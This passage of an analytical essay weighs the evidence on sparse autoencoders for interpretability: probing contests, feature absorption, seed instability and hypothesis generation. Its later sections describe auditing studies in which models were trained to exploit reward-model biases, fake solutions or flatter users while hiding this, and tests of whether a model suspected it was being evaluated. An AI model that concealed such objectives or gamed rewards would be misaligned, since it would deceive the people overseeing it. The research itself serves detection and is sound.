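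Some supporters have lowered their claims openly. Wiblin introduced the interview by reporting that Nanda thought his most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead". His summary describes a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". This honestly admits a defeat, but a modest claim is harder to refute than a bold one unless somebody explains what would count as a medium-sized success and what would fall short of it.

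### Reasons for patience

A failed prediction doesn't show which of the ideas behind it was wrong, as the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century. When Smith and colleagues predicted that SAE probes would do better on unseen jailbreaks, they assumed both that their SAE had captured harmful intent and that a probe with few inputs generalises better than one with many. Either assumption could have been false.

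Blaming an auxiliary assumption is legitimate if one then tests it. Smith and colleagues did this by fine-tuning their SAEs on chat data, which helped only partly. Arad and colleagues blamed AxBench's choice of latents. This implied that latents with high output scores would steer better, and they did. Lakatos would count this as a small progressive step. If Arad and colleagues had only said that AxBench must have used the wrong latents, they would have protected SAEs without learning anything.

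Lakatos also thought people should be lenient with young programmes, which may need decades before they make successful new predictions. A sceptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023, wrote that current work seemed very far from useful. But the sceptic granted that it is hard to be confident that a new field won't work, and that methods can become useful by slowly getting more powerful.

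How much leniency this justifies depends on what one counts as the programme. SAEs for language models were still young in autumn 2026, at about three years old. Hendrycks and Hiscott date the wider effort to look inside networks back more than a decade, which justifies less leniency. If every new method counts as a new start, the wider effort will never be old enough to judge. Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend made the general objection that a standard with no time limit never requires anyone to stop. Lakatos replied that people may rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they don't hide its poor record. That doesn't set a deadline, but it rules out presenting SAEs to a funder without mentioning the comparison with linear probes.

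The philosopher Larry Laudan offers a more useful defence in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), where he separates the reasons for accepting a theory from the reasons for pursuing it. People should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems so far, but they may reasonably work on a weaker rival that is improving faster. A company could therefore use linear probes to catch harmful requests while its researchers continue to study SAEs. agarriga's post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* makes this kind of case. It calls the turn against SAEs "an overcorrection" and defends them as a research direction, which is compatible with all their losses to baselines.

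But Laudan's defence requires evidence of improvement, and that evidence is mixed. Newer SAE designs did hardly any better than older ones in Kantamneni and colleagues' probing tests, while steering with SAEs improved much more. Activation oracles, which compete with SAEs for the same researchers, also improved considerably in Bauer and colleagues' tests. Someone who takes Laudan's advice may therefore have good reason to pursue interpretability but little reason to pursue SAEs in particular.

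### When a change of claim is legitimate

Researchers should be free to change their minds about what a method is good for, since many inventions turned out to be useful for something their inventors didn't have in mind. A changed claim is legitimate if the researchers make a new prediction, name the method theirs has to beat, and say in advance what result would count as failure.

"SAEs are valuable for discovery" is too vague to test. A testable version could involve twenty models, each with a different misleading cue planted in its training data. One group of investigators would get an SAE, and another would get the same number of hours with the models' outputs and a chatbot to suggest ideas. The claim could be that the SAE group will identify the cue in at least five more models than the other group. If it identifies the cue in only two more, the claim has failed, even if the SAE produced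 interesting latents.

The method has to be compared with the best alternative that people would really use. The investigators also mustn't choose the cues after browsing the latents. Casper objected to Anthropic's steering examples for this reason, and wanted researchers to take a list of edits from somebody else's paper and try to make them with an SAE.

Setting a threshold in advance is the most effective way to prevent a claim from being quietly weakened. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, fixed numerical thresholds before its analysis so that a claim that missed one could not be "silently re-scoped to a weaker form". It credits this with three of its most useful results. One concerned attribution patching, a fast way to estimate how much each part of a network matters. Near the end of training, its estimates tended to run opposite to the directly measured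 effects. With a looser standard, the researchers might have called the estimates approximate and kept using them.

If a claim fails such a test, its supporters can make a narrower one, but the new claim has to meet the same conditions. They should also count the earlier failure when they decide how much to spend on the next attempt. Suppose SAEs lost the contest over planted cues. Someone might still think, perhaps correctly, that SAEs were good at finding cues in scientific data. That would be a reason to fund one more experiment, but not to ignore the first result when funding SAEs.

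## Whether losing on known concepts counts against the discovery claim

The 2025 losses on known concepts may also count against SAEs as a tool for discovery, depending on why SAEs lost. If they lost because their latents don't match the concepts in the model, a researcher who browses the latents for surprises should worry too. But if even perfect latents would have lost, she can infer little from the losses about the latents she is browsing.

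### What the jailbreak experiment tested

Nanda thought the result on unseen jailbreaks was informative, because a complete and crisp set of concepts should have done better. Marks disagreed. He thought that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into latents that people understand, a probe restricted to a few of those latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He was glad somebody had tested it, but had found the arguments for it somewhat weak.

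The "question mark" latent that identified the harmless requests in the same project shows how he could be right. It may have detected question marks perfectly, but a probe built on it would still have failed on new data because question marks, though easy to name, were the wrong cue.

Smith and colleagues came to share some of this doubt, writing that their experiment had left them much less sure whether even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data. They thought the SAE might have lost because it was bad, because the model had no simple concept of harmful intent, or because the misleading cues had latents just as good as those for the real signal. The last two could happen even with a perfect SAE. They guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that a model's "true" representations might give a probe only a mild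 advantage.

Nanda answered that the size of the gap mattered. He would have been happy with SAEs that came close to the linear probe, but a big gap suggested to him that they hadn't found the right concept, whatever the cause. He also said that this experiment alone hadn't changed his mind, and that he had also put weight on failures in other tasks and on the many defects researchers had found in the latents. His team disagreed about how much weight the jailbreak result deserved.

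Marks accepted that defects in the latents should lower people's opinion of SAEs. But he thought losses to simple baselines count against the whole field, not just SAEs, because if a plain classifier does the job, fewer tasks need interpretability than people had thought. He included linear probes among such classifiers when nobody looks at the direction they have learned.

He also said that in a fair probing experiment, a person would choose which latents the probe may use based on what the latents mean, as in SHIFT. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a small version of this on three tasks with changed text, using OpenAI's o1 model in place of a person. The model ranked eight latents by how relevant their labels were to the task. Keeping only the top latent raised AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but they concluded that the third task needed all eight. The gains were much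 smaller than the performance drop from the changed text, so misleading latents were probably not the main problem.

### Why a probe on latents starts behind

A commenter on the post thought the contest was unfair from the start, because the SAE loses information. The equations for the SAE show where it goes. A linear probe with weights $w$ computes $w \cdot x$, plus a constant. Since $\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i d_i$, this can be split up as

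$$w \cdot x = w \cdot c + \sum_i f_i \,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot (x - \hat{x}).$$

A probe that uses every latent can reproduce the sum by giving latent $i$ the weight $w \cdot d_i$, but it has no access to the last term, which is the linear probe's output on the SAE's reconstruction error. A probe restricted to 16 latents also loses most of the sum.

An SAE probe can sometimes do things that a linear probe can't, because the SAE's encoder isn't linear, so the commenter went too far in concluding that an SAE probe can learn only a subset of what a linear probe can. Suppose one entry of the activation is 3 for angry text, −3 for joyful text and 0 for calm text, and the task is to detect emotion of either kind. No linear probe on that entry can do this, because angry and joyful text lie on opposite sides of calm text. An SAE with the latents $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 1)$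 makes the task easy, because the latents add up to 2 for angry or joyful text and 0 for calm text. On most of the 2025 tasks, though, this advantage didn't make up for what the SAE probe had lost.

The linear probe also has the advantage that researchers fit its direction to the same labels they use to score it. The SAE learned its latents without those labels, and its probe can only choose among them and weight them. The commenter asked what happens if the model's own concept, which they called "schmarmful intent", differs slightly from the human one. If the two concepts agree on 98% of the benchmark's requests, a latent that matches the model's concept perfectly will be marked wrong on the other 2%. A linear probe can mix in other directions until it matches the human labels almost exactly, so it will score higher even though the latent describes the model better.

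The commenter suggested testing whether latents can predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. In that test, a latent for the model's own concept should have the advantage. Smith and colleagues deliberately did not test this. They labelled a harmful request as harmful even if a jailbreak stopped the model from refusing it. Their choice makes sense for a company that wants to catch harmful requests, but it makes the score a poor measure of whether a latent matches something in the model.

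These arguments explain why an SAE probe might lose even if nothing is wrong with the SAE's latents, but they don't fully rule out a problem with the SAE. Smith and colleagues point out that if harmful intent were just a fuzzy category that depended on the labellers' values, it would be surprising for a linear probe to generalise so well. The latents also lack the information in $x - \hat{x}$, so nobody who browses them will find a concept that lies mostly in that remainder.

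### How far one loss should change a person's mind

Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a belief in light of evidence, makes it clear where Marks and Nanda differ. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that SAEs find the model's real concepts, and $L$ the event that an SAE probe loses to a linear probe. Then

$$P(H \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(L \mid H)\,P(H) + P(L \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}.$$

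Neither Marks nor Nanda gave figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Two people start with a 50% belief in $H$, and both think an SAE that has not found the real concepts would lose 90% of the time. The first, who agrees with Marks, might think an SAE that has found them would still lose 80% of the time. After a loss, this person's belief in $H$ falls to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.45), or about 47%. The second, who is closer to Nanda, might put that chance of losing at only 30%, so the same loss lowers their belief to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45), or 25%. They can agree about what happened in the experiment and still disagree about $P(L \mid H)$.

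Repeated losses don't settle the matter either. After three independent losses, the first person's belief falls to about 41% and the second's to below 4%. If each loss was likely even if the discovery claim is true, several losses are still weak evidence against it. So the defects Nanda mentioned matter more to the argument than the number of tasks on which SAEs lost.

The discovery claim is also weaker than $H$. A list of latents could be incomplete and inaccurate in places but still suggest good hypotheses. An SAE with such latents would lose to linear probes almost as often as a useless one, so a loss is little evidence that an SAE is useless for discovery. Peng and colleagues are therefore right that the 113 tasks say little about discovery. But they are right because they need the latents only to suggest hypotheses, so someone who needs more from the latents can't use the same defence.

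Since the argument depends on how likely a good SAE is to lose, the best way forward is to examine the latents directly.

### Latents with holes in them

Researchers found one defect by investigating why SAEs were losing on a very simple known concept, the first letter of a word. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) compared linear probes with Gemma Scope latents and found that no SAE matched the probes. One latent had an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1 for detecting words that start with S. F1 combines how often a detector is right when it activates with how many cases it catches. The latent looked like a good detector, but it did not activate on the word "short".

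Another latent, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, supplied the "starts with S" information instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but it was about five times as active on the word, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching this latent off made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short". When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

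An SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by folding a general concept into the latent for a more specific one. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and both are fully present in the activation. Representing them with separate latents incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. If a single latent represents both, its direction is their sum, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$ and the reconstruction is just as good. This works because "short" always starts with S. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, gives other pairs with this structure, such as pigs and mammals, and describes a typical result as a latent that covers 95% of the words starting with S and inexplicably misses an arbitrary 5%.

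Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for the more general feature failed to fire exactly when the specific one was present. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, but changing width or sparsity didn't eliminate it. Smith and colleagues mention a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, that seems to have reduced the problem substantially.

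So a loss on a known concept can be good evidence about latents if somebody traces its cause. In this case, the probe showed which words the latent should have covered. Absorption does limited damage to discovery as Peng and colleagues understand it, because a latent with a few gaps would still give a researcher the idea of first letters. It is much more serious for someone who treats an inactive latent as a sign of safety, because a latent for deception might look reliable on every example anyone has inspected and still fail to activate on one particular kind of deception.

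### Different seeds, different latents

If a model has one true set of concepts and SAEs find it, then two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn roughly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which determines the SAE's starting weights. They paired up the latents of the two SAEs so as to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder directions both produced that pairing, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

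On Pythia 160M, a small model, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a typical one had about 35% of its latents with no counterpart in any of the other eight. These unshared latents had somewhat worse labels on average, but many were easy to interpret, so a single SAE misses interpretable concepts that another would have found.

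How much SAEs agree depends on their design. SAEs with the original sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs with that penalty had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2. Longer training also increased agreement, while adding latents reduced it. The effect of adding latents is some evidence against the hope that larger SAEs would converge on the true features.

A more recent study makes the disagreement look less alarming. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent is to have a similar counterpart in another training run. The stable latents accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare features of the surface text. Still, different SAEs tended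 to find the same small region of the activation space and divide it up differently, so the unstable latents weren't simply noise.

Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing an SAE's latents as one useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than as a complete list of the model's concepts. A researcher who wants more candidates can train another SAE if she has the resources. An incomplete list is a bigger concern if she is looking for something rare, because a latent can have little effect on average and still matter a great deal in the few cases where it is active.

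### Random networks and partly random SAEs

Another way to test the latents is to train SAEs on a network that has learned nothing, much as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model label the latents and score the labels. In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. As a control, they replaced the input with fresh random noise for each token, and the scores fell to nearly chance.

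The likely explanation is that text has structure of its own, and a random network preserves some of it. If a network gives the word "Tuesday" a consistent activation, an SAE can learn a latent for it, and that latent will be easy to label whether or not the network can do anything with the word. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. They explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models, and they cite earlier work in which trained networks did clearly better than random ones, on chess games and on a single-layer language model.

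A high label score therefore doesn't show that a latent is one of the model's concepts. This doesn't matter for studying headlines, but studying the model also requires interventions like the ones Lindsey and colleagues used on the "rabbit" latent.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made the SAE partly random instead. In one version, each latent's decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In stricter versions, either the decoder directions or the encoder weights never changed at all. The headline comparison, mostly on Gemma 2 2B, was very close:

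| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels at predicting when latents are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe on one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An example of the editing test is to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

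However, a "partly random" SAE can still learn a lot. A latent that starts at right angles to a concept's direction can turn until its cosine similarity with that direction is 0.6 and still satisfy the 0.8 rule. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn which texts should activate each latent. With the decoder directions completely frozen, the SAE explained only 58% of the variance and its editing score fell to about 0.6. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents had label scores above 0.7. Training therefore matters on most of these measures except probing, where an SAE with completely frozen directions could match a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, almost any concept will match some of them by chance.

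They describe their findings as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs. They also noticed that ordinary training often leaves the decoder directions near their random starting points, which might help explain why different seeds give different latents. Short training may be partly responsible. They used 500 million tokens, whereas Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion and found that the overlap between seeds grew during training.

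The other experiment bears more directly on discovery, because the directions to be found were known in advance. It used artificial activations made from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents, enough for one per direction. Some directions were common and others very rare, as concepts are in real text. Although the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The TopK design recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions that any SAE found were among the most common.

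The artificial data may have been harder than real data in one respect, because 20 directions at once is a lot for 100 dimensions. The SAEs in the Gemma comparison typically had 160 latents active in 2,304 dimensions. The artificial data was easier in another respect, because the directions occurred independently and so absorption could not arise. The SAEs were biased towards common directions because a rare direction contributes little to the average reconstruction error, which is also true for SAEs trained on real data. An auditor looking for something a model does once in a million conversations is looking for the kind of concept that these SAEs usually missed.

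## How discovery methods do against other ways of discovering

Researchers can test whether SAEs are a good source of ideas by comparing them with other sources, but they have to count the right thing.

Suppose two methods, A and B, get the same budget and the same texts. Each proposes 50 concepts that might explain some outcome, and researchers check them on texts that neither method has used. They confirm 20 of A's concepts and 25 of B's, including 18 that both methods proposed. That leaves 2 confirmed concepts that only A found and 7 that only B found.

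A's supporters could truthfully report 20 discoveries, but B also finds 18 of them, so someone who already uses B would gain only 2 concepts by adding A. This unique yield is the right measure for the discovery claim, which is that SAEs find concepts researchers would otherwise have missed. Totals can also understate A's value. If the two lists shared only 5 confirmed concepts, A would still find fewer than B, 20 against 25, but it would add 15 new ones and be well worth having.

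The costs have to be equal because a researcher who can afford A could spend the same money on more of B. Suppose another 50 proposals from B would bring 4 new confirmed concepts. B is then the better choice if A's 2 concepts cost as much as those 50 proposals, but A is better at a tenth of that price.

### Headlines, speeches and restaurant reviews

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) came close to running this comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. The same five people later defended SAEs as discovery tools in a position paper (Peng and colleagues). In HypotheSAEs, the method in the earlier paper, an OpenAI model turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. The researchers train a small SAE, with about a thousand latents, on these embeddings and use a regression to pick the latents that best predict the outcome. GPT-4o then labels those latents, and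 each label serves as a hypothesis.

They also proved a result that explains when a label is good enough. Let the outcome lie between 0 and 1, and let $S$ be the gap between its average when something is present and its average when it is absent. Then

$$S_{\text{concept}} \ \ge\ S_{\text{latent}} - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{m},$$

where precision and recall measure how well the labelled concept and the latent agree, and $m$ is the share of texts without the concept or the share on which the latent is inactive, whichever is smaller. Say a latent has a gap of 0.20, precision and recall are both 0.9, and $m$ is 0.95. The concept's own gap must then be at least 0.09. If precision or recall drops to 0.5, the formula guarantees nothing, and the researcher has to rely entirely on checking the concept on new texts.

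The contest had three rivals:

- BERTopic sorts texts into clusters by topic, and a language model names the clusters.
- NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome, has a language model label its units, and keeps the labels that improve the prediction.
- HypoGeniC shows a language model some labelled examples and asks for hypotheses, then asks for more based on the examples it got wrong.

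Each method proposed 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets. One contained pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on readers for the same article, and the task was to explain which headline got more clicks. The others contained Yelp restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and speeches from the 2005 to 2007 US Congress with the speaker's party. GPT-4o-mini labeled whether each hypothesized concept was present in each held-out text. A hypothesis counted as confirmed if it significantly predicted the outcome in a regression that included the method's other 19 hypotheses, after correcting for the number of tests.

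| Hypotheses confirmed, out of 20 | HypotheSAEs | NLParam | BERTopic | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 15 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Restaurant reviews | 15 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Speeches | 15 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Total, out of 60 | 45 | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| Cost on the speeches | $1.29 | $69.92 | $0.19 | $11.02 |

This is a clear win, and the SAE's low cost makes it more impressive. NLParam and HypoGeniC need a language model to read every training example for every hypothesis, so Movva and colleagues let them use up to 50 times as much money and time as their own method. Even then, they could use only 20,000 of the speeches and reviews. The smaller sample can't explain the result on headlines, where every method had the whole training set and the SAE won by the largest margin.

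The totals count some ideas more than once. Six of the SAE's fifteen confirmed hypotheses about restaurants are complaints about staff or service. Together, HypoGeniC's hypotheses predicted the star ratings slightly better than the SAE's did, but Movva and colleagues point out that HypoGeniC's best ones, such as disappointment with the overall experience, nearly restate the rating.

Two further tests measured what HypotheSAEs finds that earlier work did not. The first used 300 short phrases that earlier researchers had compiled as marking a speaker as a Republican or a Democrat. Counting those phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 confirmed hypotheses from a longer run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74. Of the 33, 28 remained significant after controlling for the phrases. In the second test, which used headlines, all 15 of the SAE's confirmed hypotheses remained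 significant alongside five from an earlier study that had also used a language model.

Neither test shows how many of the older findings the SAE missed. The published lists for headlines allow a rough count of what the SAE and its rivals each missed. About nine of the SAE's fifteen findings have no counterpart on any rival's list, including that headlines about embarrassing situations attract clicks and that headlines about the environment put readers off. The rivals found that puns and inspiring transformations reduce clicks, and neither is among the SAE's confirmed hypotheses. Several methods found that surprise increases clicks and that asking the reader a question reduces them. The exact count depends on when two descriptions express the same idea, but the SAE clearly made more than one or two unique findings on this dataset.

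I would be more cautious about the comparison with prompting. -- 

HypoGeniC, which asks a language model for ideas, used GPT-4o-mini, while the larger GPT-4o labelled the SAE's latents. Both models date from 2024. Movva and colleagues reasoned that a language model can consider only a few examples at a time, but newer models can consider more. The result is strong evidence that SAEs beat topic models at this task, but weaker evidence that they beat a good current chatbot.

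This SAE also describes texts, not a network that anyone was trying to understand. Its discoveries are about readers and politicians, so they are more direct evidence for using SAEs in social science than in safety work.

A follow-up, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), changes the step that selects latents to account for other factors the researcher names. In principle, the researcher could name the concepts a cheaper method had already found, and the SAE would then yield only hypotheses about what those concepts leave unexplained.

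### Comparing what models write

The same approach can compare two language models. Researchers run both models' responses through an SAE, treat each latent as a tag, and look for tags that are much more common in one set. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* reports that Grok 4 is more careful than other leading models to state its assumptions. The fuller paper, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), measures such differences. Requests for more context were 45.6 points more common in Grok 4's responses than in GPT-5's. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B produced corrupted characters 35.4 points more often than a Qwen model did.

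Few people would think of testing for corrupted characters, but anyone who read a sample of the responses might notice them, and so might a language model. The obvious alternative to the SAE is therefore to give a language model both sets of responses and ask how they differ. The title of a 2026 paper by Elias Kempf, Neel Nanda and others gives its conclusion: *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing*. If that holds up, the SAE could find real differences but few that a simple baseline would miss.

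Looking inside the models may help more when one is a fine-tuned copy of the other. Minder and others had a language-model agent compare activations before and after fine-tuning. It inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models. The method subtracts one model's activations from the other's, so the result is evidence for interpretability but not for SAEs in particular.

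### Teaching chess to grandmasters

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself and became far stronger than any human, so it may have concepts that no person has. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts. McGrath, who later defended unsupervised discovery at Goodfire, was one of the researchers.

They didn't use an SAE. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so for each position they compared the line it preferred with lines it had rejected. They then searched for a direction $v$ with as few nonzero entries as possible that satisfied

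$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ is the activation along the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ the activation along a rejected one. Such a direction stands for something that the preferred plan has more of. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

Most of the directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the directions. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining directions because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

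Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards, and the last player's gain was a single puzzle. One concept involved provoking a small pawn weakness that later made a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of the four puzzles before and two of the four new ones after.

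All four players studied the extracted concepts, so nobody knows how much they would have improved by studying the same number of AlphaZero positions chosen at random. The later puzzles may also have been easier. A "correct" answer meant AlphaZero's move, so some of the gain could have come from general familiarity with its style. The researchers ran the random-position control only on the AI student, which learned considerably faster from the concept's positions than from random ones, but people might not.

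People had also learned from AlphaZero without looking inside it. Sadler and Regan had studied its games and noticed that it tended to advance pawns at the edges of the board. A proper comparison would give one group of grandmasters the extracted concepts and another group a good book on the games. The study shows that strong players can probably learn something from concepts taken out of a network, but it doesn't show that they needed the network's internals to learn it.

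### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a model they had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams of human investigators found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how such a model is given its secret. Training on invented documents first teaches it about an Oxford paper that catalogues 52 preferences shared by all reward models, such as liking chocolate in recipes. Further training teaches it to act on 47 of these preferences while hiding the reason. To win, an investigator must discover that the model knows it is exploiting documented errors in reward models, not just notice that it adds chocolate to recipes.

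A team's success doesn't show which of its tools were responsible. Bricken and others later replaced the human teams with language-model agents, which can repeat the investigation with different tools. Their agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, and failed with one trained without them. This raised the worry that the SAE was an elaborate search engine for incriminating text. An investigator who has the documents could search them directly.

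Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder, their tool for describing activations in English, on generic text only. SAEs didn't reliably help the agents in any version of the test. They revealed latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the concept of reward-model bias that connected them. The natural language autoencoder helped when the agents could search either none of the training data or all of it. When they had only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, plain search worked well and the autoencoder gave no further help. Agents with all the data did worse at searching because they assumed the problem had started later in training and mostly looked there.

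So the tool added the most where the main alternative was unavailable. Noqta, a technology site, reports that agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and under 3% without it. That is a large relative improvement, but agents with the tool still failed most of the time.

In the test, the tool also had help that a real auditor wouldn't have. The researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias. When they trained it on a later layer, its descriptions included particular biases but not the concept that explained them. An auditor facing an unknown problem would have to try several layers without knowing which one to trust. The researchers also changed the grading rules inherited from the earlier experiment so that reports got credit for evidence from the model's internals. The old rules had probably been too strict, and the researchers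 checked the new ones against their own judgement of 22 reports before freezing them.

### Descriptions that may be invented

The natural language autoencoder often gets details wrong, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that further training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. They also concede that a language model given the full text would probably score well on their main tests of the autoencoder's descriptions, so those tests don't show that the tool adds anything.

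Their tests supported the advice to look for recurring themes, which were true more often than isolated details. Deleting a true claim from a description also made the rebuilt activation worse, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. Both checks covered claims about what the text contains, and the descriptions may be less accurate about what the model was thinking.

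Interventions can partly check the tool's descriptions of a model's activations. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt saying it would be rewarded for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the tool's description to say that even numbers were penalised, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. This is good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using, but each important claim needs its own intervention experiment.

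The closest comparison with reading the model's own words comes from tests of whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated. The tool flagged suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never expressed suspicion in writing. On an evaluation about blackmail, reading the transcripts caught more cases than the tool did, partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. Each method seems to find cases that the other misses. But the 7 evaluations count as cases that reading missed only if the tool's descriptions were right, and the researchers say that linear probes, or asking the model afterwards, might have worked too.

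### AuditBench

Testing tools on a single planted secret gives little evidence about discovery in general. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to compare tools across 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, favouring Russian interests in policy discussions and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. For each behaviour, they trained some models on invented documents about it and others on chats that demonstrated it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using either examples of good denials or a stricter method, KTO, that also penalised confessions.

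An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tools paired a black-box method with a second language model that wrote many varied prompts and collected the answers. One had the model under study continue raw text outside the chat format, and succeeded 58.0% of the time. Another had it write the user's next message (53.2%), and a third supplied the first words of its answer (51.6%). Without the second model, none of these methods did better than chat alone.

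Five tools used the model's internals: an SAE, an activation oracle, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into likely next words. Their results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Average of the five internal tools, compared with chat alone | Best black-box results |
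|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Example denials | 6.7 points better | 86.6% with text completion |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% with text completion |
| Chats | Example denials | About the same | Modest gains |
| Chats | KTO | 3.8 points worse | No tool gained more than 2.1 points |

Some results differed from the average. Steering towards honesty made results worse everywhere, because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed up these false leads. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

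An SAE's successes need to be compared with those of other tools. On models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE added. The activation oracle found it in 14 runs, and two of the black-box tools with helpers found it in 15, so the SAE's result is less impressive than it would seem by itself. For another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, none of the internal tools helped, while the tool that wrote users' messages succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on another. It produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the behaviour.

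The comparison wasn't perfectly even. The best black-box tools relied heavily on the helper, and the agent could tell the helper what to look for, whereas the SAE tool reported on a fixed set of 50 general prompts. The agent also wasted good evidence when it investigated the models that faked programming solutions. The SAE revealed latents for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might get more out of an SAE, but the researchers had spent considerable effort filtering the SAE's output to make it usable.

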